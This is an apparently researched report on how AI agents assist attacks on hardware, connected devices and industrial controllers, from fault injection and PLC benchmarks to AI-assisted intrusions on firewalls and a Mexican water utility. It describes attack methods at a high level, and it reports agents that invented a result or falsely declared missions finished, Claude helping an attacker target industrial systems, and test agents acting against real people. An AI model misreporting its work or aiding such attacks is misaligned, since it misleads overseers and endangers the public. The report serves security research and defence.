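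- **Fault injection** means disturbing a chip for an instant, for example through its power supply, so that it makes an error, such as skipping a signature check.
- **Side-channel analysis** infers secrets from physical traces of a chip's work, such as its power use or the time a calculation takes.

An attacker does not always need the victim's own device. They can buy the same model of router, for example, and take it apart at home. Any flaw or password they find that is the same in every unit will also work against the victim's router, but a secret unique to the unit they bought will not.

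### What people and instruments supply

A language model cannot unscrew a case, find the right contacts on a board or attach a cable. The agents that Bajaj and colleagues used to search firmware had to ask people to operate the radio equipment. Kaiser got access to the cable modem's hardware before an agent started work on it.

A laptop owner's project from summer 2026 shows how a person and a model can divide such a job. According to TechRadar's *Could this be the end of BIOS-locked laptops?*, a Reddit user had Claude Code help analyze the firmware of an HP laptop and alter its signature check so that it always passed, which exposed 55 hidden settings. Installing the altered firmware required physical access and a hardware flasher, a device that writes directly to a memory chip. The headline of *AI enthusiast mods BIOS with Claude Code* (Tyson, 2026) credits AI with defeating the laptop's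 RSA-2048 signature checks. The project did this by changing the program that does the checking, not by breaking the cryptography.

Even when an agent's computer is connected to a device, the agent may not know what the device is physically doing. Molloy (2026), in *Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser*, points out that a coding agent can write, build and install firmware but "cannot see the LED". If the firmware should make a light blink and the light stays dark, the agent may know only that the installation succeeded. Molloy connected Claude Code to a logic analyser, which measures electrical signals, and the measurements revealed problems that the agent could not have found by reading the code. Molloy's work was ordinary engineering, but an attacker's agent would have the same difficulty observing a device.

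Models have only recently become good at programming such devices. EmbedBench, a benchmark of 126 cases, tested ten models from early 2025 or before on embedded programming and circuit design. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score when given a circuit diagram, 55.6 percent, but fell to 50 percent when it had to produce the diagram itself. Reference material and compiler error messages raised the score with a diagram to 65.1 percent, so feedback helped even without measuring instruments. The models did poorly at rewriting programs for Espressif's ESP-IDF kit, where the best score was 29.4 percent. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since by October 2026 Molloy could assume that Claude Code would get firmware running on a chip.

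An agent connected to laboratory equipment can try an attack, measure the result and choose its next attempt without waiting for a person. The agent also needs a way to restart the device, because attempts often crash it, as when Codex froze the Samsung television.

### Fault injection as a search

*GlitchLab* (Hossain, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that injecting a fault is straightforward once the equipment is ready, but finding a disturbance that has a useful effect is hard. The disturbance has to coincide with the right operation inside the chip and be strong enough to affect it without causing a crash. Useful combinations of timing and strength are rare and differ between devices and programs, so an attacker may need thousands of attempts.

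GlitchLab, a product of the test equipment company Keysight, uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next one. It also distinguishes a crash from a normal response or a useless error, because each suggests a different adjustment, while simpler methods record only success or failure. Hossain and colleagues tested two versions of its search on three copies of a training board. Both versions found a useful fault in every trial, including one that made the board accept a wrong password. Two standard optimization methods failed to find that fault within 5,000 attempts. On the other programs, GlitchLab needed 2 to 85 times fewer attempts than the methods compared with it.

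Neither version of the search uses a language model, so if an AI agent finds a working fault on an automated bench, a conventional search program might have done just as well. A language model could help more with other tasks, such as reading the chip's documentation, writing the control software or recognizing that a search is in the wrong place. People would still have to prepare the bench, and Hossain and colleagues also assume that somebody has already found a way to disturb the chip's power.

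A hardware security specialist's experience suggests that a model's advice can be valuable. According to a summary of the conference talk *AI go Beep Boop!* (Laurie, 2026), Adam Laurie spent six weeks trying and failing to inject a fault into a chip, then succeeded in seven minutes after a single conversation with ChatGPT. The difference is striking because the expert and the chip were the same before and after the advice. The whole job would not necessarily have taken seven minutes with ChatGPT, though, because Laurie already had a prepared bench and six weeks of failures to describe to the model. The summary doesn't include ChatGPT's suggestion, so readers can't judge whether another specialist would have suggested the same thing.

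Laurie later built a system in which AI directs the attack hardware, using a $7 circuit board, and demonstrated it live. For at least some attacks, the price of equipment is no longer much of an obstacle.

### Claude Code and the ESP32

In spring 2026, researchers reported using Claude Code, an AI agent, to "reproduce" a fault-injection attack that bypasses secure boot on an ESP32, a widely sold commercial chip. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #35* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026), the notes for a security show recorded on 14 May, lists their post, "AI-FI: Giving Claude Code Glitch Skills for Bypassing Secure Boot", and gives their claim in a one-line description.

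The weakness was therefore already known. More than six years earlier, Hackaday's *The ESP32 Laid Bare* (2019) reported that a researcher called LimitedResults had defeated the chip's secure boot and firmware encryption by disturbing its power supply. *Breaking Espressif’s ESP32 V3* (Delvaux, Mune and colleagues, 2024) reports that several teams broke the original 2016 version of the chip with fault injection. Espressif hardened the 2020 version by adding redundant checks to the boot ROM and changing the cryptography behind secure boot, but Delvaux and colleagues broke that version too. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning Bypassing Secure Boot and Flash Encryption Using EMFI* (2023) acknowledged that an attacker could use an electromagnetic disturbance to get past both protections.

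Claude's training data may have included published accounts of these attacks, or the researchers may have supplied them. Either way, Claude had access to evidence that the chip could be broken and roughly how. That removes much of the uncertainty that makes fault injection slow, because after a thousand failed attempts on an unfamiliar chip, an attacker cannot tell whether to keep searching or whether the attack is impossible.

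The one-line description doesn't include the number of attempts or how Claude and the researchers divided the work. The title refers to a "skill", which in Claude Code is a package of instructions that people can prepare for the agent. The researchers probably supplied some of the expertise this way, and somebody had to connect the chip to the equipment. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an agent can help carry out a published physical attack, but weak evidence about its autonomy.

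The result counts as an exploit on the five-level scale, like the secure boot bypass in Google's laboratory. It also goes further than Mjolnir's unverified reports of missing safeguards against fault injection.

Two of GlitchLab's developers, van Woudenberg and Velegalati, also teach *Glitching Edge AI*, a course on attacking the chips that recognize objects for cameras, drones and other machines. Disturbing a chip can make an object disappear from the system's view or add one that is not there, while the software keeps running unchanged. Such an attack could have physical consequences without giving the attacker control of the device. The course covers how AI agents can automate these attacks, but its description gives no success rate.

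### From a debug port to a cloud service

An AI agent can use a debug port more easily than it can carry out fault injection, which requires a precisely timed disturbance. Once a person has attached a cable to the port, the agent can send commands and read the replies, much as it would on an ordinary computer.

An attacker can also use the port to reach systems beyond the device. If they copy a camera's firmware and find the key that identifies the camera online, they may be able to impersonate it to the maker's cloud service. The key would expose only that camera's data if the service is well designed, but a poorly designed service might accept the same key for every camera of that model.

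In *Agent Smith Gets Hardware*, Plogas announced a demonstration of such an attack, planned for 10 July 2026 at a WeAreDevelopers conference. The target was a cheap device from a shop. AI agents running on a small, cheap computer were to probe the debug connection, extract secrets from the firmware and intercept the device's Wi-Fi traffic with its cloud service. They would decide what to probe and extract with "zero human intervention".

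The announcement describes a plan and contains no results. According to the plan, the agents will intercept cloud traffic, but that wouldn't necessarily let them break into the cloud service, because the traffic might be encrypted or contain nothing that gives access to an account. The claim of no human intervention can apply only to the work after setup, since a person had to choose the device and provide the physical connection. Plogas planned to show what the agents missed and what happened when a device was properly protected. Those results would reveal more about the agents' limits than a successful attack on a device chosen for a demonstration.

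### Side-channel analysis from recorded measurements

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it processes. An analyst can record the power use during many encryptions and test which guess about the secret key best explains the variations. Recording requires equipment and a suitable connection to the chip, but an agent can do the statistical analysis on a computer.

*SCA-GPT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent for this second part. The agent assesses whether a device meets an international standard for resisting side-channel attacks, which normally requires an expert to choose the tests and interpret the results. It can consult a knowledge base drawn from 155 documents and use specialized analysis tools. A September 2026 revision of the paper evaluates the agent on 13 sets of real measurements from smart cards, microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips.

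| Model in SCA-GPT | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.7% |

An assessment took just over four minutes on average. An agent without the specialized scaffold never succeeded, while the three models scored within seven percentage points of one another, so the scaffold made far more difference than the choice of model. As with FirmPilot, experts had built their knowledge into a system that could then work without them.

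Success here means completing an assessment that conforms to the standard, which is different from stealing a key. The plain agent's score of zero may be partly due to detailed requirements that an attacker would not have to meet, such as reporting which clause a device violates. Zhou and colleagues started from existing data, so their results do not show whether an agent could make good recordings from a new device.

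Researchers have explored using language models for side-channel analysis for several years but have produced little comparable evidence. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) identifies AgentSCA as the first language model agent for physical side-channel analysis. That 2023 system read descriptions of the hardware, wrote test programs and improved them using statistical results. But *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026) reports that nobody had systematically studied using language models to discover and analyze side channels.

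### Old chips and hardened chips

The targets in these demonstrations were a chip family with published attacks, a training board and a cheap consumer device. Attacks on better-protected hardware have required far more effort. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes an attack that took from about 100,000 to several million restarts of the console. The console randomizes its timing, which makes it harder to disturb the right operation.

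The RP2350, a recent microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, includes detectors for the disturbances used in fault injection. Raspberry Pi invited the public to attack it, and *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues) shows that people could still inject faults and extract secrets. Raspberry Pi then released a revised chip. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack on that version that used a laser to restore permanently disabled debug access. The attack required destructive preparation of the chip and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. An AI agent might reduce the number of attempts or the hours of analysis, but the attacker would still need the laser and somebody able to prepare the chip.

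New chips are not always this difficult to attack, so a chip's age is only a rough guide to its resistance. In June 2026, Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning AES Key Recovery Using Voltage Fault Injection on ESP32-S3* (2026) confirmed that a researcher had attacked the encryption hardware in a newer ESP32-family chip by disturbing its power supply.

A few successes on easy targets are not enough to estimate how often agents would succeed on other chips. A better test would use a chip with no published attack and give the same prepared test bench to an AI agent, a conventional search program and a human specialist. Comparing their attempts and requests for help would show what the language model adds.

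The ESP32 demonstration is directly relevant, however, to products that contain the older chips. A weakness in the boot ROM remains for the life of the product, so an attacker only needs an agent that can help repeat a known physical attack rather than discover a new one.

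## Controlled tests on connected devices and industrial controllers

The ESP32 demonstration doesn't show how often the same agent would succeed. Controlled tests can measure success rates by repeating fixed tasks and counting the failures. *ExploitGym* did this for ordinary software, and several 2026 studies do it for connected devices and industrial controllers. Their headline success rates range from 31 to 95 percent, largely because they used different targets and defined success differently.

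### Ninety-five percent on practice targets

*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate, but on the easiest targets. It tested a pair of agents, both running on ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking. One agent scans the target's network services, looks them up in a public database of ready-made exploits and plans a series of attacks. The other chooses a tool or script for each attack and runs it. If an attack fails, the agents try a different approach.

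The researchers defined 13 attacks, such as recovering a default password, reading personal data or shutting down a network service, and ran each one 20 times. Of the 260 runs, 247 (95.0 percent) succeeded.

Ten of the attacks were on IoTGoat, router firmware deliberately built with common weaknesses for people to practice on. The agents succeeded in 189 of 200 runs (94.5 percent). The other three attacks were on Metasploitable2, where the agents succeeded in 58 of 60 runs (96.7 percent). Metasploitable2 is a general-purpose computer system built for practice, not a connected device, but the researchers used it as a stand-in because some of its services also appear on devices. Both targets ran as virtual machines, and their weaknesses are publicly documented.

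The 95 percent figure therefore measures how reliably the agents carried out known attacks on targets built to be vulnerable to them, not how well they find new flaws. The test was also narrower than the number of runs suggests, because repeating one attack 20 times shows how consistent the agents are but reveals little about how they would do with a different attack or device. Each of the 13 attacks worked at least 16 times out of 20, so the result amounts to 13 successful tasks on two targets.

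The model's training data may also have covered this exercise, but it would not cover a private company's door lock. In an example that Swinea and colleagues published, the model had to choose among six scripts and justified its choice by recalling which kind of flaw the IoTGoat challenge was about.

In seven of the 13 failed runs, the model refused to help with an attack. In five others it wrote a faulty command and failed to correct it, and in one it invented a result. Without the refusals, the success rate would have been about 98 percent.

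The agents took about eight and a half minutes to run all ten IoTGoat attacks in sequence, and less than four when they ran some at the same time. The test did not involve discovering vulnerabilities, but many real devices also have default passwords and outdated services, so being able to run these attacks is useful to an attacker.

### Small industrial devices

Many industrial sensors and meters run on microcontrollers with no ordinary operating system. Unlike a Linux router, they have no command line for an attacker to use and no files to search, so much of what a model has learned about attacking computers does not apply.

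In *APIOT*, ElZemity, Arief and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools for building individual network messages but no ready-made exploits, so each agent had to work out which messages a device would mishandle. In each mission, the agent first disrupted the devices on a network, then blocked its own attack and checked that the block worked.

The paper reports 290 runs and a success rate of 90.0 percent, but that rate covers only the 70 main runs, all with MiniMax M2.5. Adding up the results of all 290 runs gives 258 successes, or 89 percent. Success rates varied widely between conditions, which neither overall figure shows.

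The main runs covered seven combinations of network layout and communication protocol, with ten runs each. The agent succeeded in every run for six of them. It succeeded in only three runs for the seventh, in which the devices used CoAP, a lightweight protocol for small devices, and sat behind two intermediate layers of the network. In this setup, the agent usually crashed the first device, then produced only empty responses when it had to work out how to reach the next one.

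A further 150 runs compared five models on the simplest network layout.

| Model | CoAP, with guidance | MQTT, with guidance | CoAP, without protocol hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

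MQTT, another messaging protocol, was harder because the attack required several steps in the right order. GPT-5.4 scored zero, even though it did as well as any model on the other two tasks. In all ten MQTT runs, it looked around the network two or three times and then reported the mission finished without trying an attack. A different scaffold might have prevented this failure of persistence.

ElZemity and colleagues also tested the agent under the supervision of an ordinary program, which they call the overseer. The overseer blocks an action that the agent keeps repeating, stops the agent from attacking a device that has already crashed, and moves it to the next stage when it gets stuck. In a comparison, all 30 missions succeeded with the overseer, and 27 of 30 succeeded without it.

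A difference of three runs is weak evidence that the overseer prevented failures, because all three failures would fall among the unsupervised runs about one time in eight even if it had no effect. The reduction in effort was clearer, with supervised missions averaging 21.7 turns compared with 27.3 for unsupervised ones. The agent tried to repeat itself almost as often with the overseer as without it, so supervision limited the effects of these attempts but did not stop the agent from making them.

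The agents' remedies were network filters that stopped harmful messages from reaching a device. The paper calls these filters patches, but the agents did not repair any firmware. The flaw remained, and an attacker who got around the filter could use it again. Filters are still useful in a factory, where installing new firmware may mean stopping production. In every successful main run, the agent confirmed that its filter worked.

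ElZemity and colleagues conclude that a lack of expertise no longer holds attackers back on such devices, but their test is too artificial to support such a broad claim. The firmware was deliberately vulnerable and ran in an emulator. The emulator could run only one of the microcontrollers at a time, so simple programs that imitated a crash replaced the others. The researchers say it is an open question whether the results would carry over to finished products and real chips. In most missions, success also meant that a device crashed or shut down, and a crash is only a proof of concept on the five-level scale.

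### From access to a physical effect

An industrial controller (PLC) repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sends commands to the machines. This loop makes it easy to overestimate an attack.

Suppose a programmable logic controller (PLC) keeps a water tank half full. An attacker who can reach the PLC over the network and read the water level has access to the PLC. If the attacker changes a stored value and the PLC confirms the change, it has accepted a command. But the water level may not change, because the PLC's program may not use that value or may overwrite it a moment later. The attacker might also switch on the pump and raise the water level until a safety rule opens the drain. The attack has a sustained physical effect only if the tank stays too full.

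Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) similarly finds that the outcomes of recorded attacks depended on whether the intruders understood the machinery.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents get along this path. It used four real PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, each connected to a computer that simulated four industrial processes: a water tank, a heater, a heated mixing tank and a set of four linked tanks. The controllers ran real programs, but the water and heat were simulated and could not cause damage.

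Each of five models attempted all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run was limited to 100 actions and one hour. The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some readings from the process. It was not told which protocol the PLC used, which stored values controlled which machines, or how the control program worked.

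To ensure that any failure could be attributed to the agent, the researchers first left each system alone for an hour to confirm that it stayed stable, then used a script written with inside knowledge of the system to confirm that the harmful goal was achievable. They scored the runs from independent recordings of the network and the process, so an agent could not pass by claiming success.

| Stage reached | Runs | Share of all runs |
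|---|---|---|
| Found the PLC's control service | 191 | 80% |
| Read data from the PLC | 142 | 59% |
| Had a command accepted | 141 | 59% |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 57% |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 | 48% |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 | 31% |

Counting accepted commands as successful attacks would have given a success rate of 59 percent, nearly twice the share of runs that ended in a sustained effect.

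In 98 runs, the agent never managed to read data from the PLC. Of the 142 runs that did read data, 137 went on to change a relevant value, but in 62 of those the agent could not hold the process in the harmful state. The laboratory PLCs accepted changes from anyone who could use their protocol, so the agents did not need to find a vulnerability. Like the altered car messages described earlier, these attacks produce a physical effect without first taking over the device's software.

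Early failures depended heavily on the PLC. Agents read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider in 58. They found the Beckhoff's control service in every run but read data in only 12, and they found the Mitsubishi's control service in only 12. Each manufacturer's controller has its own protocol and connection requirements. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever met those of the Beckhoff and the Mitsubishi.

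Zhou and colleagues also ran the test on a software PLC with a widely used protocol. Every agent reached the stage of changing a relevant value, and half of the 60 runs ended in a sustained effect. On the real controllers, 55 percent of the runs that reached that stage ended in a sustained effect. An unfamiliar protocol therefore stopped some agents from reaching that stage, but it did not make the rest of the attack harder for the others. The researchers advise plant operators not to treat an unfamiliar protocol as a defense.

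Among runs in which agents changed a relevant value, they achieved the harmful goal in 25 of 34 with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks. The linked tanks were harder because each tank affected the others, and the agent had to overfill one while keeping another within a narrow range.

The built-in protections left gaps. In the single tank, the harmful range began slightly below the level that triggered the protection, so an agent could keep the tank too full without setting it off. In the heated mixing tank, the protection responded to a high level but did not adjust the heater, so the tank could be too full and too hot at once. Engineers usually set such limits to guard against accidents and faults, and an attacker can look for the gaps they leave.

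More detailed readings from the process also helped the agents. In 90 matched runs, the number that ended in a sustained effect rose from 38 to 57 when agents had these readings. The agents became better at judging what their changes had done, but no better at getting into the PLC. An intruder who can see the plant operators' screens would have a similar advantage.

### What the average hides

The overall rate of 31 percent combines one strong model with four much weaker ones.

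| Model | Runs with a sustained effect | Combinations with at least one success | Combinations with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38 of 48 (79%) | 16 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 of 48 (31%) | 10 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 9 of 48 (19%) | 4 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 of 48 (17%) | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 48 (10%) | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

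GPT-5.5's 79 percent is more relevant than the average because an attacker would choose a capable model. In the 40 runs where GPT-5.5 changed a value that the process uses, it reached the goal 38 times. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the best result today is probably higher. The weaker models' scores may partly reflect refusals, which Zhou and colleagues counted as failures.

GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once in each of the 16 combinations, but it also failed at least once in seven of them. The researchers reset everything in the laboratory after a failure. A real attacker might not get another attempt, because a failed one could alert the plant's staff. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, points out that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even an unsuccessful attack might interrupt a service.

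The test favored the agents in some ways. They started with network access to the PLC, no operator was watching, and the researchers did not test the independent safety equipment that can shut down a plant when its PLC misbehaves. But the rules barred the agents from reprogramming the PLC or running a program that kept changing its values, both of which a real attacker could try.

### Getting to the controller

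In many plants, an attacker must get through ordinary office computers before reaching a PLC. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on this whole route in a simulated network called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the test as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and works alone. According to AISI, its simulations have no defenders and don't penalize agents for setting off alerts.

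The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 failed in the same part. GPT-5.5 was by far the best model in *PLCBench*. That is compatible with its failure in Cooling Tower, because the *PLCBench* agents could reach the PLC from the start.

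AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. This was a later version of the same model rather than a new release, so a named model's score can go out of date even if its name stays the same.

The newest models do much better on ordinary networks. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy simulates a corporate network, not a power plant. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes and estimates its computing cost at $50. It adds that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks,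 that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The GPT-6 models would probably do better in Cooling Tower too, since the earlier models got stuck on the ordinary computers there. AISI does not appear to have published their results on it. It had also paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident it reported in August, in which agents with internet access acted against real people outside the test. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

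*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports on experiments by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory for operational technology (OT), the systems that run physical equipment. The agents met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment, which *PLCBench* could only simulate. But because the agents always succeeded, the experiments don't show the limits of their abilities, while *PLCBench* shows which controllers and processes agents had trouble with.

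Other tests cover preparation for an attack. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report in which Claude helped develop strategies for attacking PLCs that water utilities use. The security company Frenos had ten models plan attacks on industrial systems, with 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Sabin reports that three models produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 18 to 32 percent.

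Frenos did not name the models, so readers cannot compare these scores with other tests or tell whether the low ones reflect refusals. Its co-founder said a better scaffold might have raised the scores. A plan is also further from a physical effect than any stage in *PLCBench*, where 62 runs failed even after the agent had changed a value the process uses.

### The same tasks a year apart

The tests so far used different models on different targets, so they cannot show how fast models are improving at a given task. Forescout, however, repeated its 2025 test in 2026. In two tasks, the model had to find the flaw in a short piece of code, and in two others it had to write an exploit for a small practice program.

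The fall in research failures from 55 percent to none exaggerates the change. In 2025 Forescout tested 50 models, including poor ones sold on criminal forums. In 2026 it tested eight, chosen for their good predecessors or good scores on other tests.

A fairer comparison uses the five developers whose models appear in Forescout's results for both years. In 2025, none of their models fully solved both research tasks, and in 2026 all five did. Successes on the exploit tasks fell from five to three, but OpenAI's newer model refused to write exploits, while its predecessor had written them. The main change over the year was in autonomy. In 2025 a researcher had to carry out the model's instructions and correct its course, while in 2026 the agents worked alone.

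Forescout then gave the 2026 models a more realistic target, OpenNDS, an open-source program that many routers and Wi-Fi access points use to show a login page before letting someone online. Forescout chose an old version with flaws its researchers already knew about, and removed some of the easier ones. It asked each model five times to find a critical flaw that would let an attacker run code.

| Model | Research tasks solved | Exploit tasks solved | Successful OpenNDS runs |
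|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 2 of 2 | Refused | 0 of 5 |

Only 5 of the 40 OpenNDS runs succeeded. In 28, the model reported something that was not a critical, exploitable flaw, and in 7 it wrongly concluded that there was no such flaw. Kimi K2.5 had a perfect score on the small tasks but produced only false alarms on the real program. These false alarms weaken Forescout's claim that such models make it possible for inexperienced attackers to exploit vulnerabilities, because a beginner would have trouble telling them from real flaws.

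Four of the five successes were also rediscoveries of a single flaw that had been public since 2023. The models made the same mistake about one technical detail, and Forescout suspects that the error came from the public description. If so, they may have remembered the flaw instead of finding it. In the fifth success, Claude Opus 4.6 found a new flaw in OpenNDS that lets an attacker run commands. Forescout's researchers had missed it in their earlier review, and it was still present in the latest version.

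Forescout found three more new flaws in that latest version with more elaborate scaffolds. One scaffold was RAPTOR, an open-source set of Claude agents that sorts through the alerts of conventional code scanners. It dismissed 66 of 72 alerts. Another Claude agent tested the remaining six on a running copy of OpenNDS and dismissed four, which left two real flaws. One was a memory error that can crash the program and might let an attacker run code. The other was a set of memory leaks that can use up a device's memory within minutes.

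A conventional scanner had flagged both flaws, so the agents contributed by separating them from 70 false alarms. RAPTOR missed the flaw Opus had found from a simple request, because RAPTOR's scanners cannot follow data from the main program into the scripts it calls. Forescout found the fourth flaw, which also involves those scripts, by adding rules and better prompts to its own similar system.

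## How AI changes the threat to devices already in use

Attackers have already used AI against devices, but the two best-documented attacks of 2026 were much simpler than what researchers have done in the lab. One attacker broke into firewalls in more than 55 countries, and another tried to reach the control systems of a Mexican water utility. Investigators found no sign in either case that AI had discovered a new flaw in a device.

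### Two recorded attacks

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A FortiGate is an embedded system that controls traffic between an organization's network and the internet. The attacker got in by scanning the internet for management pages open to anyone and trying common passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. This was enough where the owner required only a password.

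The attacker copied each firewall's settings, which contain passwords and a description of the network behind it. Scripts written with AI sorted this information, and the attacker used it to enter organizations' internal networks.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan and write tools. Amazon's investigators rate the attacker's skill as low to medium and believe that the same campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. This estimate of uplift is an informed judgment rather than a measurement. The attacker's notes mention several known flaws in other products and show that most attempts to exploit anything difficult failed, often because the owner had already installed the fix. When an exploit didn't work, the attacker could not adapt it, even with AI, and moved on to easier victims.

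*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes how an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the Monterrey metropolitan area's water utility in January 2026, during a campaign against several Mexican government organizations. The attacker used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyze the stolen data.

When the attacker asked Claude to survey the office network, it found a server that connects office computers with industrial equipment. Claude identified the server as important, although the attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

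A correct guess could have been serious, because the server's software can control industrial equipment as well as monitor it. In *PLCBench*, the best model usually caused a sustained physical effect once it could reach a controller. Still, Dragos reports that AI gave this attacker no new techniques against industrial systems. It mainly saved time, because Claude identified the server within hours.

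In both cases, investigators learned from the attacker's own files that AI had been used. The FortiGate attacker had left plans and code on a publicly accessible server. Skilled attackers, who are the most able to use AI to find new flaws, are less likely to make that mistake, so the public record probably underrepresents them.

### The argument from slow fixes

Neither attacker needed a new flaw, so these cases cannot show how much AI's ability to find flaws endangers devices. The usual reason to expect that it will is an argument in four steps:

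1. AI makes flaws in device software cheaper to find.
2. Many products contain the same old code, so one flaw can expose many devices.
3. Fixes reach those devices late or never.
4. The risk to devices already in use therefore rises.

The evidence for the first step is strong. Kaiser estimates that AI cut the Broadcom research from months to less than a week. Anthropic (2026) reports that large searches by its models produced 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software in the year to 2 November. Outside security firms judged 94 percent of the 6,376 they had reviewed to be real.

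Some of the affected projects are common in devices, though many have little to do with them. The published entries include 12 flaws in wolfSSL, an encryption library designed for embedded systems, and two in dnsmasq, which many home routers use to assign network addresses. Another is in open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange data.

The second step is also well supported, since AMI, Insyde, Phoenix and Microsoft all base firmware on EDK II, according to Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*. But attackers may have to adapt an exploit for a shared flaw to each maker's build. AI may make that easier too.

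Slow fixes were a problem long before AI agents existed. SC Media's *Three years after Pantsdown baseboard vulnerability, pants are still down* describes a flaw in server management controllers that NetApp dealt with immediately but Quanta Cloud Technology had still not dealt with three years later. Binarly (2024), a firmware security company, reported an almost six-year-old flaw in an Intel server product. Intel replied that the product no longer received updates.

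AI is now adding to the backlog for the programmers who maintain shared code:

| Flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported bugs with a fix doubled, but the number without one tripled. Some of those reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an outside check. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, which also reports that several maintainers had asked the company to slow down. After a shared project fixes a bug, a device's maker still has to build the fix into new firmware, and the device's owner has to install it.

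Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. Kershaw warns that turning public details of a flaw into a working exploit now takes only hours with AI tools.

Suppose a server maker delivers an update 90 days after a flaw becomes public. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, the servers are at risk for 60 days. If AI lets attackers write the exploit in one day, the servers are at risk for 89 days. For a router that never gets an update, the 29 extra days hardly matter, because the risk lasts until somebody unplugs it. AI affects such a router more by increasing the number of known flaws and of people who can exploit them.

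So the first three steps are sound, but the conclusion holds only if attackers also want to use these flaws and can reach the devices. The EDK II and Broadcom flaws show how far each part of the argument holds in practice.

### The EDK II embargo

The companies that knew about the network-boot flaw in EDK II planned to keep the details secret until January 2027. AMI, which supplies UEFI firmware to hardware makers, ended that plan by publishing the fix in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read.

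| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Google's team finds the flaw |
| Early September | Anthropic's model finds it |
| 15 October | TianoCore adds the fix to EDK II |
| 22 October | TianoCore publishes its advisory |
| 11–13 November | Dates on HPE's corrected firmware |
| 30 November | Anthropic says updates could take months to reach servers |
| January 2027 | Planned end of the embargo |

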